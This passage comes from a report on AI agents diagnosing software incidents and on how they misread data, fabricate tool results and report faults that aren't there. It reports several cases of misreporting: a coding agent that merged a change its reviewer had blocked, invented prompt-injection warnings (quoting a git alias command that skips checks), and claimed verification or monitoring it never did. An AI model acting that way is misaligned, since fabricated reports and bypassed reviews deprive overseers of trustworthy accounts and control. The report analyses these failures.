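All five models misread data in at least two-thirds of their runs, even though they come from different companies and differ in ability and price. Kim and colleagues infer that the main problem is the agent framework, which all the models shared. This software around the model divides up the work and passes messages.

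The study can't establish this, because the models share more than a framework. They are all language models trained in broadly similar ways, and they may all tend to turn numbers into a plausible story. If so, they would misread data at similar rates in any framework. Kim and colleagues themselves describe the misreading as "a structural property of the generation process", which sounds more like a property of models than of the software around them.

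Testing different models in the same framework is one way to separate the two explanations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results for three of the company's models in the benchmark's own framework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 34.9%, each averaged over three runs. The framework therefore can't be what kept Kim and colleagues' models at 12.5% or below, since Opus 4.6 got almost three times as many right using it.

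Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, instead kept the models the same and changed the framework. In RCA-agent, two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, answered 13.1% and 13.4% of the questions correctly, hardly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the new framework, they answered 43.9% and 40.6% correctly.

The new framework, EviRCA, uses ordinary code instead of the model for most of the data handling. The code works out what was normal for each metric over the whole day and looks for sustained departures from it. It also searches the traces for slow or failed calls and the logs for unusual bursts of messages. It records each anomaly on a short "evidence card" with the component, the start time and some possible reasons. The model reads the cards and can look up more detail with a few fixed tools, but it can't write its own code.

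The code also treats metrics differently depending on their usual values. If a metric is usually near zero, a rise must exceed a minimum absolute size as well as being large in relative terms, because even a tiny increase from near zero can be a large relative change. If a metric is always close to its maximum, no upper threshold can catch a fault, so the code marks the metric as uninformative and uses other evidence.

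Both the model and the framework clearly affect accuracy. Neither comparison counted misreadings, but Wang and colleagues examined why their system still failed. Among failed cases with a single fault, the faulty component was missing from the evidence only 22.5% of the time. In most of the others, the model had the evidence but picked the wrong component, reason or chain of events. So the model still misjudged the evidence, even though the framework had no executor, no prose summaries and no model-written code.

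Some of that may be due to the data. Of the cases that at least one model failed, both failed 81% to 87%, depending on the system. Wang and colleagues infer that the evidence is often ambiguous, for instance between slow and lost network traffic. This argument has the same weakness as Kim and colleagues', because the two models shared a framework and may also share tendencies. Gopal and Krishnan tried to sort their agent's failures more directly, by giving a second agent the right answer and asking it to argue for that answer from the extracted evidence. They attributed a failure to reasoning if the second agent could do this, and to the data otherwise.

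Telling a model where to look isn't enough either. When they built the benchmark, Xu and colleagues' engineers picked the 53 of its 1,263 metrics that they considered most useful for diagnosis. Wang and colleagues gave two models only these metrics, reduced to one reading a minute, and allowed them a single attempt at an answer. The models got about 15% right. The reduced data and single attempt will have hurt their performance, but the result fits other evidence that finding the relevant data is often easier than interpreting it.

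### How current general agents do

RCA-agent was built for one job, but most developers would use a general coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches in August 2026, using the same four models in each. They also tested their own addition, OpsHarness, which gives a general agent a growing set of notes about the system it is diagnosing. The table shows the percentage of OpenRCA questions each combination answered correctly, averaged over the three systems.

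| Model | RCA-agent | General agent | General agent with OpsHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.8 | 44.9 | 58.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 28.0 | 20.2 | 40.2 |

The general agent did better with two of the models, about the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse with DeepSeek-V4. These differences are based on few cases, because Huang and colleagues tested only the last fifth of the incidents from each system. Judging by the percentages, only 11 of those incidents were from the telecom system. DeepSeek-V4's better overall result in RCA-agent is due entirely to that system, where it solved five incidents in RCA-agent and two in Codex. On the other two systems, it did slightly better in Codex. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a lead in a combined score may not hold on each of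 the systems included in it.

The general agents have a clearer advantage on unfamiliar systems. On RCAEval, a second benchmark built by introducing faults into three open-source applications, they averaged 38.0%, while RCA-agent averaged 5.1%. RCA-agent's design evidently suits little beyond the benchmark it was released with.

OpsHarness made the largest difference. It works much like the engineer who wrote down that session counts fluctuate. After each incident, a person tells it the cause. It compares successful and unsuccessful investigations and proposes rules for reading that system's data, including warnings about misleading signals. It then tests each proposed rule on other past incidents and keeps the rule only if accuracy doesn't fall and costs don't rise much. On average, it rejected 37% of the proposals.

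The testing was essential. By the last batch of training incidents, OpsHarness was diagnosing 83% correctly, compared with 43% for a version that never learned. A version that kept every rule that helped on the incidents it came from was right only 33% of the time, worse than not learning at all. In one case, after missing several network faults, it gave network anomalies more weight and then misdiagnosed processor and memory faults as network faults, though it had previously diagnosed them correctly. A team that writes such rules by hand for its own agent could easily make the same mistake.

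Huang and colleagues, several of whom work at ByteDance, were testing their own product, which needs a supply of incidents with confirmed causes. Even so, the improvement appears with all four models, which supports their explanation that the agent made the error on os_022 because it lacked information about that particular system.

The benchmark *ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM, measures false findings more directly. It uses 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. For each incident, an agent lists the components it thinks caused it. If the list omits a true cause, the agent scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of listed components that are true causes, so an agent that lists the only true cause and one other component scores 50%.

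When ITBench-AA came out in May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first, at 56.2%. Every model ran in the same agent program, so the improvement comes from the models.

Models that investigated for longer didn't necessarily do better. In the May results, GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM say that models which investigate too much tend to add components that weren't at fault to their lists of causes. Jha and colleagues found that agents that examined more components succeeded more often. The two findings are compatible because an agent can spend many turns on the same few components. It is also debatable whether some of the components counted as wrong answers were really not at fault.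 For example, an agent that names the tool the benchmark's designers used to cause the failure has arguably understood the incident very well.

The newest models make almost no mistakes on one recent test. In Edge Delta's *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?*, updated in October 2026, an agent must identify which recent code change caused an incident, or recognise that none did. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were right in all 108 of their attempts. Weaker models often blamed a harmless change, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in most of the incidents that no change had caused. Edge Delta sells AI agents for this kind of work and wrote the test scenarios.

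GPT-5.5 scored 92% on Edge Delta's test, 46% on ITBench-AA and 44.9% on OpenRCA, so a high score on one test is a poor guide to performance on another. The tests differ in their scoring rules and in the evidence they give the agent. In Edge Delta's scenarios, the agent can read each suspect change and work out whether that code could have produced the symptoms. In OpenRCA, it has only telemetry to judge whether a jump in an error counter means anything.

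## How agents report events that no tool returned

The errors described so far began with real data that an agent selected badly or misunderstood. Agents also invent observations with no data behind them, and report these in the same confident tone as everything else they write. One developer's record of a night's work shows how such reports arise and how close he came to acting on them.

### A coding session on 30 May 2026

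Jeff Huber was building a web and phone app as a hobby, using two agents. Claude Code wrote each change and submitted it for review as a pull request. Codex reviewed the change, which merged automatically if it passed. Huber set the direction and approved anything risky. This had worked well, and Codex had once found six bugs that a first review had missed. According to Huber's account, *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, the trouble began at 02:32 Pacific time on 30 May 2026, two days after he switched Claude Code to a new model, Claude Opus 4.8.

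Claude Code merged a change that Codex had blocked. It had sent the merge command in the same batch as the command that fetched Codex's verdict, so the merge went through before Claude Code received the verdict. Codex's objection was correct, and a follow-up change fixed the fault.

Five minutes later, while writing the description of a pull request, Claude Code added a security warning about a prompt injection that no tool had returned. It wrote that the injection had appeared in a tool's output when it read a file of build instructions, and was meant to make the agent create a shortcut in Git, the program that tracks changes to the code. It also wrote that the text wasn't in the file itself and that nothing had run. At 02:39, before publishing the description, the agent searched for anything resembling an injection, found nothing and withdrew the claim.

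A reviewer could easily have believed this warning, because anyone who opened the file would have found it clean, as the warning described. Only the record of what the tool had returned could contradict the warning.

At 02:51 the agent made the same claim again with different details. Huber had just asked whether it was OK, because it seemed to be making a lot of mistakes. The agent told him that one of the files holding Codex's review output contained an instruction to run `git config --global alias.ci "commit --no-verify"`, which would create a shortcut for saving changes without running the usual checks. It asked how to proceed, and he chose to investigate the injection before doing anything else. Then he became suspicious and asked whether it was real. The agent searched both review files for the text, found no match, and at 02:53 told him that it had invented the incident.

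Huber then asked the agent to write a handoff document for a fresh session and told it that the document must contain no hallucinations. The agent wrote that a command had returned an "obviously-bogus dump of sequential integers", running from 404 to over 1,000. The command had twice returned an empty list. The agent noticed the error when it reread the document at 03:01.

The agent therefore found two of the false claims by rereading, and Huber's question exposed the third, which he had already acted on. Elsewhere in the post, he says his question exposed all three, which doesn't match his timeline. Codex exposed none of them because its job was to review the code, not Claude Code's account of what had happened.

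Claude wrote the narrative of the night at Huber's request and took the quotations from its transcript, marking one whose exact wording it couldn't confirm. The sequence of events therefore comes partly from the agent that made the false claims, though the quoted messages are specific and include times.

### Huber's explanations

Huber suggests that the agent was confused about the state of its work and made up a plausible story to fill in what it was missing. Its instructions were full of warnings about prompt injection, which made an injection the most readily available story. The session was also very long, and Claude Code had repeatedly condensed its history. The agent added to the confusion by repeatedly batching actions with the checks that should have come before them.

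All of this is conjecture from a single session, and Huber says he can't see inside the model. Some of it comes from the model's own account, which described an "instinct" to send more commands when a command returned nothing. That account is also generated text and may be wrong, especially since the same agent had invented an attack minutes earlier.

Huber doesn't consider the change of model as a possible cause, although he had used Claude Opus 4.7 on the project for about ten days before switching. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a web page by an independent Claude Code user, collects complaints from the same period. Several users said the problem stopped when they returned to Opus 4.7. This is weak evidence, because the page's author sells a handbook on false claims by Claude Code and people who file complaints aren't a representative sample. But it is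 a reason not to attribute all the fabrication to session length.

### When a tool returns nothing useful

Experiments support the idea that models fill gaps in tool output. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could provide, such as an account balance or a server's processor use. The tool never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model answered dishonestly, almost always by stating a value that the tool output couldn't support.

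How often the model answered dishonestly depended heavily on how the tool failed. When the output had the status "error", the model never gave a dishonest answer. When the status was "ok" but "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, it answered dishonestly 45.3% of the time. With an empty result, it did so 8.1% of the time. Across all conditions, only one response in 5,111 gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. Some of the dishonest answers repeated a garbled value as if it were the real one, so the model invented values less than 14.1% of the time.

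Adding an instruction to state whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering cut the model's dishonest answers to 0.87%. Instructions only to verify the output worked less well. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to giving an answer. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

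*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on real files and databases in 2,100 runs where a tool failed or returned damaged output. The models stated a wrong or unsupported result in 17.3% of the runs, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Many of these errors came from incomplete data. In one case, an agent received only half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. This is a misread observation, since the agent added up real rows. A separate comparison kept the task the same and changed only what the tool returned. The models gave false answers 35.2% of the time with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. False answers after an empty result or a refusal are closer to invention, because the tool had returned no data to misread.

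Kaynar and colleagues also tried telling the agents never to fabricate a value. This lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7% and helped most when a tool returned an explicit error. It made no real difference with partial data, because an agent that hasn't detected a problem doesn't apply the instruction. Huber's demand for a document without hallucinations may have failed for the same reason.

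The experiments are evidence against another part of Huber's account, that a confused agent sends more commands, which confuse it further. Agents that repeated the same visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. Repeating a call may show that the agent has noticed something wrong. However, the commands in Huber's session failed silently, and agents in the experiments rarely retried silent failures.

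Neither experiment reproduces the invented attack. In both, the models had to say something about a value the user had requested, whereas nobody had asked Huber's agent about security. The sequence of integers is a closer match because the real output was an empty list, which can be a valid answer, so there was no missing value to supply.

### Warnings in the instructions

Huber noticed that the invented events concerned prompt injection and unreliable tool output, both of which were prominent that night. Claude Code's operating manual, which was included in the prompt on every turn, discussed prompt injection at length, and some tools really had been returning unreliable output. A language model continues the text it is given, so a prompt that discusses attacks at length plausibly makes a report of an attack more likely.

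Three cases are too few to establish that security warnings lead agents to invent attacks, and two of them were the same story. By 02:51 the prompt also contained the first false warning and its retraction, which may have contributed more to the second false warning than the manual did. A fair test would run many similar sessions with and without the security warnings and count the invented attacks. Pasquini and colleagues showed that planted text can steer an agent's diagnosis, so removing the warnings could do more harm than good even if they do have this effect.

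### Long sessions and condensed histories

When a model replaces an agent's long history with a summary, which developers call *compaction*, it can record a guess as fact. The agent can't tell which statements in the summary came from tool output and which the model inferred. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in the summary. No earlier tool output supported 22 of those entries, and the output contradicted another three. The analysis covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often unsupported entries are harmless.

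*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a similar problem in Claude Code. When a command timed out, the summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result, and later sessions accepted that as true. An agent could report such a result in good faith without having seen the command fail.

Other evidence suggests that compaction often does little damage. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four leading models on three sets of long tasks. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no meaningful difference to the performance of the two models that could hold a million tokens. The tests measured task performance, so the agents could still have invented details along the way. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a Claude model condensed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then answered 20 questions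 about them. It got eight right, said the information for the other 12 was gone, and invented nothing, though recalling a fact on request is much simpler than keeping track of a night's work.

In Huber's session, compaction can't fully explain the third invention. The agent ran the query and misreported its result in the same turn, so the empty list should still have been in its prompt. The session's length may still have mattered, because the prompt also held a 127-item task list and pages of repeated reminders. Huber says errors became more frequent as the session grew, but he gives no counts.

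### Answers written before the result arrives

Batching clearly caused the mistaken merge. It is less directly connected to the invented events, since an agent that acts too early hasn't necessarily made anything up. But an agent that writes its conclusion before a command has run must base it on something other than the output.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs reported a tool result although no tool had run. When a model put a tool request and a final answer in the same message, the test software ended the run without running the tool. Of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran, 462 ended this way. The answer often gave the result that the model expected from the tool.

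The software caused part of the problem. The model Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under this arrangement, but in 93.5% with the standard interface for tool calls. People also missed some of the invented results. Three annotators checked 100 answers against short descriptions of the tasks, and a majority of them accepted eight in which the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

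Claude Code does run the commands it receives, but results can still be missing when it receives several at once. According to the complaints about Opus 4.8, when one of several parallel commands failed, Claude Code cancelled the others, and their results came back empty or marked as cancelled. The model then sometimes wrote the output it had expected. In one complaint, it also made up an instruction from the user. Huber describes similar conditions, in which commands returned nothing and the agent sent more of them at once, but his post doesn't say whether any were cancelled. Running a check separately and waiting for the result before acting would at least have prevented the mistaken merge.

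### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, two days before Huber's session. It includes a test of 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool to do so. The model fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that a tool ran. Opus 4.8 did better than every other model tested.

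An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, avoided inventing output on 84.8% of such prompts, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. The gap exaggerates the progress, because Anthropic built the test from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had failed. The test also uses single prompts and no tools, while Huber's agent had been using working tools for hours.

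In another test in the Opus 4.8 card, the model summarised coding work that had partly failed. It left out important failures 3.7% of the time, far less often than earlier models. The test measures omissions, which mostly make work look more successful than it was. Anthropic warns that this test and similar ones are relatively short, and that the model is most likely to show such lapses in long sessions. A later section covers how common misleading work reports are.

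The card's most useful evidence on fabrication comes from real work. Anthropic selected five examples of the model's shortcomings from about 5,600 sessions inside the company and labelled two of them as fabrication. In one, a user asked Claude to watch a group of pull requests and fix any that failed their tests. Claude started a helper agent, which stopped, but Claude repeatedly said it was still watching the pull requests, and the user kept finding the failures first. Claude wrote itself a rule about this and then broke it. More than a thousand turns later, the user asked whether it was really watching, and Claude admitted that it wasn't.

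The other example is a false finding in the full sense. A researcher suspected that a dataset's documentation named the wrong model as its source, and asked Claude to check. A helper agent couldn't confirm the source and guessed that it was Claude Opus 4.7. Claude then told the researcher that the documentation was wrong and that it had verified this itself, although it had checked only side details. The colleague who had made the dataset confirmed that the documentation was right. Claude had invented the verification. Asking Claude for the command behind its claim and the command's output, a check covered in a later section, would have shown that nothing had established the source.

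These examples don't show how often the problems occur, because people flagged them by hand and could have missed others. Anthropic also released an upgrade to Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, in July 2026.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* had reported the same weakness in November 2025. Claude, working for the attackers, often overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The report doesn't count these errors. An attacker can test a claim about a password by trying to log in, but Huber had no comparable test for an attack that had supposedly already happened, and had to rely on a search of the session's records.

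## How an anomaly is turned into a cause

An agent can read every log line correctly and still blame the wrong component. Because faults spread from one service to another, most anomalies in an incident are effects. To call an anomaly the cause, an agent needs evidence that the anomaly began before the symptom, that its effects could reach the symptom through a dependency, and that no other explanation fits as well. Without this evidence, the agent may report a symptom as the cause, a common error in the runs that Kim and colleagues examined.

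### A slow stock service

Suppose an online shop's website calls a checkout service, which calls a stock service to reserve the goods. At 14:00 the developers release a new version of the stock service that contains a slow database query. The stock service still answers every request, so it logs no errors, but each answer now takes 3 seconds. The checkout service waits 2 seconds, gives up and logs a timeout. The website tries each failed checkout twice more before it shows the customer an error. After 100 customers have tried to order, the telemetry looks like this:

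| Service | Errors logged | Usual response time | Response time now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 100 | 0.3 s | 6 s |
| Checkout | 300 | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Stock | 0 | 0.05 s | 3 s |

An agent will blame checkout if it looks for the service with the most errors, or the website if it looks for the slowest one. Searching the error logs will return nothing from the stock service.

Timing may not identify the cause. If the shop records its metrics once a minute, all three services appear to become abnormal in the same minute. A trace helps more because it shows the website waiting for checkout and checkout waiting for stock. From this, the agent can tell that the delay spread from stock to checkout to the website.

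The agent still has to rule out other explanations. Retries have tripled the number of requests that reach the stock service, so an agent could reverse cause and effect and conclude that the extra requests slowed the service. It can check which came first using the timestamps in the traces, which here show that requests rose after the service slowed. Even the new release is only a possible cause until someone finds the slow query, since a failing disk could have slowed the same service at the same time.

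### Incidents with known causal paths

To measure how often agents establish the path from a fault to its symptom, researchers need incidents in which they already know that path. OpenRCA 2.0, which Fang and colleagues released in June 2026, uses 500 incidents that began with a deliberately introduced fault. Because the researchers knew where each fault started, they could work forward and label every step from there to the symptom. An agent has to work backward from the symptom to the cause.

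Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases but traced a verified path from that service to the symptom in only 61.5%. In about a fifth of the cases where an agent named a correct service, the agent had not established how a fault there caused the symptom. These were ungrounded diagnoses, a term Fang and colleagues also use.

On a much stricter test, the agents identified the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases. *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a version of the dataset from May 2026, includes incidents with faults in two services at once. An agent fails such a case if it names only one of the two, or if it names both and adds a healthy service. Only the added service is a false finding, so the share of diagnoses containing one may be lower than 79.3%.

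That version also excludes incidents whose causal graph contained a loop. Retries that add load to an already slow service can create such a loop, so some real incidents may be harder to diagnose than those in the dataset.

Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in the ticket-booking incidents, whose causal paths they had traced themselves. They scored the agent's account against the true path from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missing and wrong entries. Even when Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right cause, it scored 0.82 for identifying the affected services and only 0.67 for the links between them. An agent can identify an affected service just by noticing abnormal telemetry, but to find a link it has to work out which service affected the other.

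Using a stronger model improved the choice of cause more than the path traced from cause to symptom. In the same framework, ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a correct cause in 90.0% of incidents and Qwen3.5-Plus in 79.2%, but their link scores on correct diagnoses were almost identical. The stronger model also lost less accuracy when the cause was further from the symptom. Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 85.5% at two steps to 57.1% at five, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed above 85%.

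### What agents leave unchecked

Lu and colleagues also examined all 154 ThinkDepth.ai runs that named the wrong cause. The table shows how often the errors most relevant to causation occurred in each model's failed runs. One run could contain several of these errors.

| Error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Misread telemetry in a way that confused the calling service with the one it called | 86.0% | 61.5% |
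| Claimed a link between two services without testing it in the traces | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Trusted the most prominent anomaly without asking whether it was a symptom | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Did not check that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |

The agents seldom forgot to check the order of events, but they had far more trouble with the causal path. Checking the order also isn't enough by itself. Gopal and Krishnan found that their agent, which preferred the earliest anomaly, often picked the point where its data began.

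These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often an agent made the same errors and still succeeded. Lu and colleagues checked this on a second set of incidents, using six frameworks and two models. Correct runs contained an average of 0.71 types of error, compared with 3.29 in incorrect runs. Every type they counted was more common in the incorrect runs.

The researchers then tried to prevent the errors. Each agent received a profile of the available data and a list of checks before its first query, and had to reconcile its conclusion with the evidence before answering. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of framework, model and benchmark. On the second set of incidents, the share of runs with an untested link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%, but confusion between the two sides of a call did not fall significantly. As in Kim and colleagues'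 experiment with prompts, the agents looked at more of the data but were no better at interpreting this part of it.

### Settling on a cause too early

Riddell and colleagues studied reasoning separately from finding and processing telemetry. They took 300 recorded failures from two systems and gave models a list of alerts for each, plus either a map of the dependencies between components or tools for exploring that map. Six open-weight models, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, produced 48,000 simulated diagnoses. Each diagnosis had to list three hypotheses. The best model included the right component and fault type among its three in only 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other.

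GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Four of these were the clearest predictors of a wrong answer:

- fixing on one hypothesis early and neglecting others
- repeating steps without making progress
- selecting evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence had contradicted it

When any one of these failures was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Difficult incidents may cause both the failures and the wrong answers, so the study doesn't prove that removing the failures would correct the diagnosis. But an agent that fixates on one hypothesis and ignores contrary evidence can hardly rule out the alternatives.

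Runs in which a model blamed a component that had only observed a symptom were more likely to contain a correct answer, which appears to contradict the other results. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement for three hypotheses. A run counted as correct if any of the three was right, and as flawed if any of them contained this error. A model that had found the cause would often add two more hypotheses to fill the list, and make the error there. An agent asked for "the three most likely causes" is likely to pad its list in the same way.

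The study also shows why a plausible path is weak evidence. In one arrangement on the easier system, Llama 3.3 offered at least one path that existed on the map in 78% of cases, but included the right component and fault type in only 29%. In the shop example, the website depends on the stock service through checkout whether or not there is an incident, so the agent needs telemetry from the incident to show that the delay travelled along that path.

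A path need not follow the calls between services, either. Removing the trace alerts often improved the models' answers, and the share with a valid path rose by up to 28 percentage points. With the traces present, the models focused on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. All six models are weak by late 2026 standards, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. GPT-5 assigned the error labels, although two of the researchers reviewed 30 runs and agreed closely.

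### Evidence found but given too little weight

An agent can also find the decisive evidence and fail to act on it. *Cloud-OpsBench*, a set of 754 faults in two applications running on Kubernetes, makes this visible. Its developers introduced each fault into a running system, confirmed that it had the intended effect, and saved the diagnostic tools' responses so that every agent can investigate the same incident. For each fault, they also listed the facts an agent must establish to confirm the cause, and allowed for different ways of establishing them.

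In some runs the agent gathered all of these facts and still gave the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 did this in 3.9% of cases on one application and 1.5% on the other, while the small model Qwen3-14B did it in 21.7% and 18.1%. Better models seem to make this mistake much less often.

The developers read a selection of failed runs. In some, a startup message already showed a missing password or a refused download, but the agent went on inspecting unrelated parts of the system. In others, the agent blamed the component producing the most errors, such as a website. When a shared database failed, agents sometimes blamed the application services that had logged the database errors. They also overlooked clues in what was missing, such as the lack of new logs from a failed component. The developers chose these runs as illustrations and did not count how often each error occurred.

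In one kind of failure, the agent checked whether a service was reachable but used the wrong port, so the connection failed. The tool output was genuine, but the agent could then treat the failed connection as a symptom of the incident when its own mistake had caused it.

### Right answers without the evidence

The stronger models more often reached a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence than the reverse. GPT-5 did so in 33.1% of cases on one *Cloud-OpsBench* application and 29.4% on the other. In one such run, a shipping service was unreachable because a routing rule looked for programs labelled `shipping_service`, but the program's label was `shippingservice`. The agent correctly reported the mismatch without ever looking at the program's label. In another, an agent correctly blamed a service's code for a delay without opening the code, which contained an instruction to pause for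 three seconds.

A strict answer key could exaggerate this problem by rejecting valid evidence that it doesn't list. The developers therefore checked 100 diagnoses from three models that were correct but had incomplete evidence. Only five had established the cause in a valid way that the key didn't include. In 73, the agent had stopped as soon as it found a telling log message or event, without tracing it to its source. In the other 22, the agent had settled on one cause while the evidence still allowed others.

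*DataTrace* looks for the same behaviour in data pipelines, where each table or query feeds the next. It scores the evidence separately from the answer. Its developers introduce a fault and record the objects, such as tables, that an agent should inspect to trace the symptom back to it. The agent gets credit for its answer if it names the faulty object. Its evidence score depends on what it opened during the investigation:

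evidence recall = objects on the recorded path that the agent opened ÷ all objects on the path

A correct answer with a score below one half counts as a lucky guess. In the benchmark's worked example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million, and no error appears anywhere. The cause is an exchange-rate table that is serving the previous day's rates. Those rates feed a payments table, then a revenue table, then the dashboard. Two agents blame the exchange-rate table. One has inspected the rates and payments and followed the path, and scores 1. The other has read only the dashboard figure and a build log, and scores one third. Scoring only the answers would rate the two agents equally.

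On average, the seven proprietary models tested named the right cause in 48% of cases, and 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate, at 68.8%, but 14.8% of its correct answers lacked support. The share of correct answers that lacked support varied much less between the seven models than accuracy did.

All the lucky guesses involved faults that had produced an explicit error. The models diagnosed 326 of these faults correctly, but in 75 of those cases they lacked enough evidence. They also correctly diagnosed 105 silent faults, like the one in the exchange-rate example, and had enough evidence every time. In a pilot test with renamed columns, GPT-5 found the cause in every case, but 92% of its answers were lucky guesses because the error message included the missing column's name. Hiding the logs made little difference if the agent still received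 the exact symptom. When the developers also made the symptom vague, correct answers and lucky guesses both became less common.

"Lucky guess" is a slightly unfair name, because an error message that names the missing column is real evidence, and an experienced engineer would start there too. But the message doesn't show why the column is missing. Someone may have renamed it two tables earlier, or an import may have failed, and each needs a different repair. The silent faults produced no such message, so the agents had to trace the path to find the cause.

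The evidence score records what an agent opened, which doesn't prove that the agent used it. It also gives credit for only one path per fault, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent could follow a reasonable route and still score below one half. The 18% figure could therefore be somewhat too high or too low.

An agent can gather more evidence and also answer more accurately. In *DataTrace*, one open-weight model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7% after training that rewarded it for inspecting the relevant evidence, and the share of its correct answers that were supported by evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. On the larger *Cloud-OpsBench* application, GLM-5.1 gathered complete evidence in 38% of cases when run in a simple agent loop and in 81% when run in Codex. Its correct diagnoses rose from 55% to 67% with Codex, but it used about 60% more tokens.

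### When the benchmark's own answer is in doubt

These measurements depend on the recorded cause being right and on an agent being able to find it in the data. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that the original OpenRCA benchmark does not always meet these conditions. In one incident, the recorded cause is high memory use on a database server called Mysql02, but the server's memory was about 98% full before, during and after the supposed fault, so the readings don't show when it began. In another, the recorded cause is a full disk on one machine, but 13 components showed anomalies, and many of them had more anomalies than that machine. In a third, two servers behaved almost identically, but the benchmark lists only one of them as the cause.

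Traversal has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a product for diagnosing incidents and presents it as the better approach. It also describes only three of the 335 incidents, too few to show how common the problem is. However, anyone with the dataset can check these claims, and academic work supports the general concern. Xu and colleagues had screened OpenRCA for such incidents, but they could have missed some. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports weaknesses in popular benchmarks, including how they introduced faults and the signals those faults left in the telemetry. Its own dataset started with 9,152 introduced faults and retains only 1,430 cases, each with a noticeable effect on users. Lu and colleagues drew their 500 incidents from this dataset.

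The objection is a good reason to distrust small differences in accuracy on the original OpenRCA and to doubt that a perfect score is possible. It applies less to *Cloud-OpsBench*, which excluded 46 of its 800 planned faults because they didn't produce stable or diagnosable symptoms, and to OpenRCA 2.0, which has verified paths.

Ambiguous labels also don't excuse an agent that confidently names a cause. If 13 components are abnormal and nothing in the telemetry singles one out, an agent can get the point only by luck, and its diagnosis is ungrounded whether or not it matches the recorded cause. A report that the evidence doesn't identify a single cause would be more useful to an engineer, but OpenRCA gives no credit for that answer.

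## Faults reported on healthy systems and bugs reported in correct code

Every incident in the previous section had a cause, even if the telemetry did not always reveal it. Agents often work on cases where there may be no fault to find. Users complain about networks that are working, bug reports stay open after someone has fixed the bug, and much of the code sent for review is correct. Agents should report that nothing is wrong in these cases, but they frequently report a fault anyway.

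### Why agents look until they find something

An agent that is asked why checkout is slow, and accepts that it is, will search for causes without first measuring how long checkout takes. The wording of a request can also change how a model judges the same code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that, compared with neutral wording, asking models to identify violations of secure-coding guidelines raised the share of real vulnerabilities they found by 16.11 percentage points, while asking them to verify compliance lowered it by 3.51 points. Wording that makes a model more likely to report real flaws may also lead it to report more flaws that don't exist.

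An agent can stop investigating once it finds a fault, but on a healthy system it can always check another log or device, and no single observation is enough to establish that nothing is wrong. An engineer might decide in advance that a normal response time and an hour without errors count as healthy. An agent rarely gets such a rule, so it may continue until it runs out of steps or finds something it can report.

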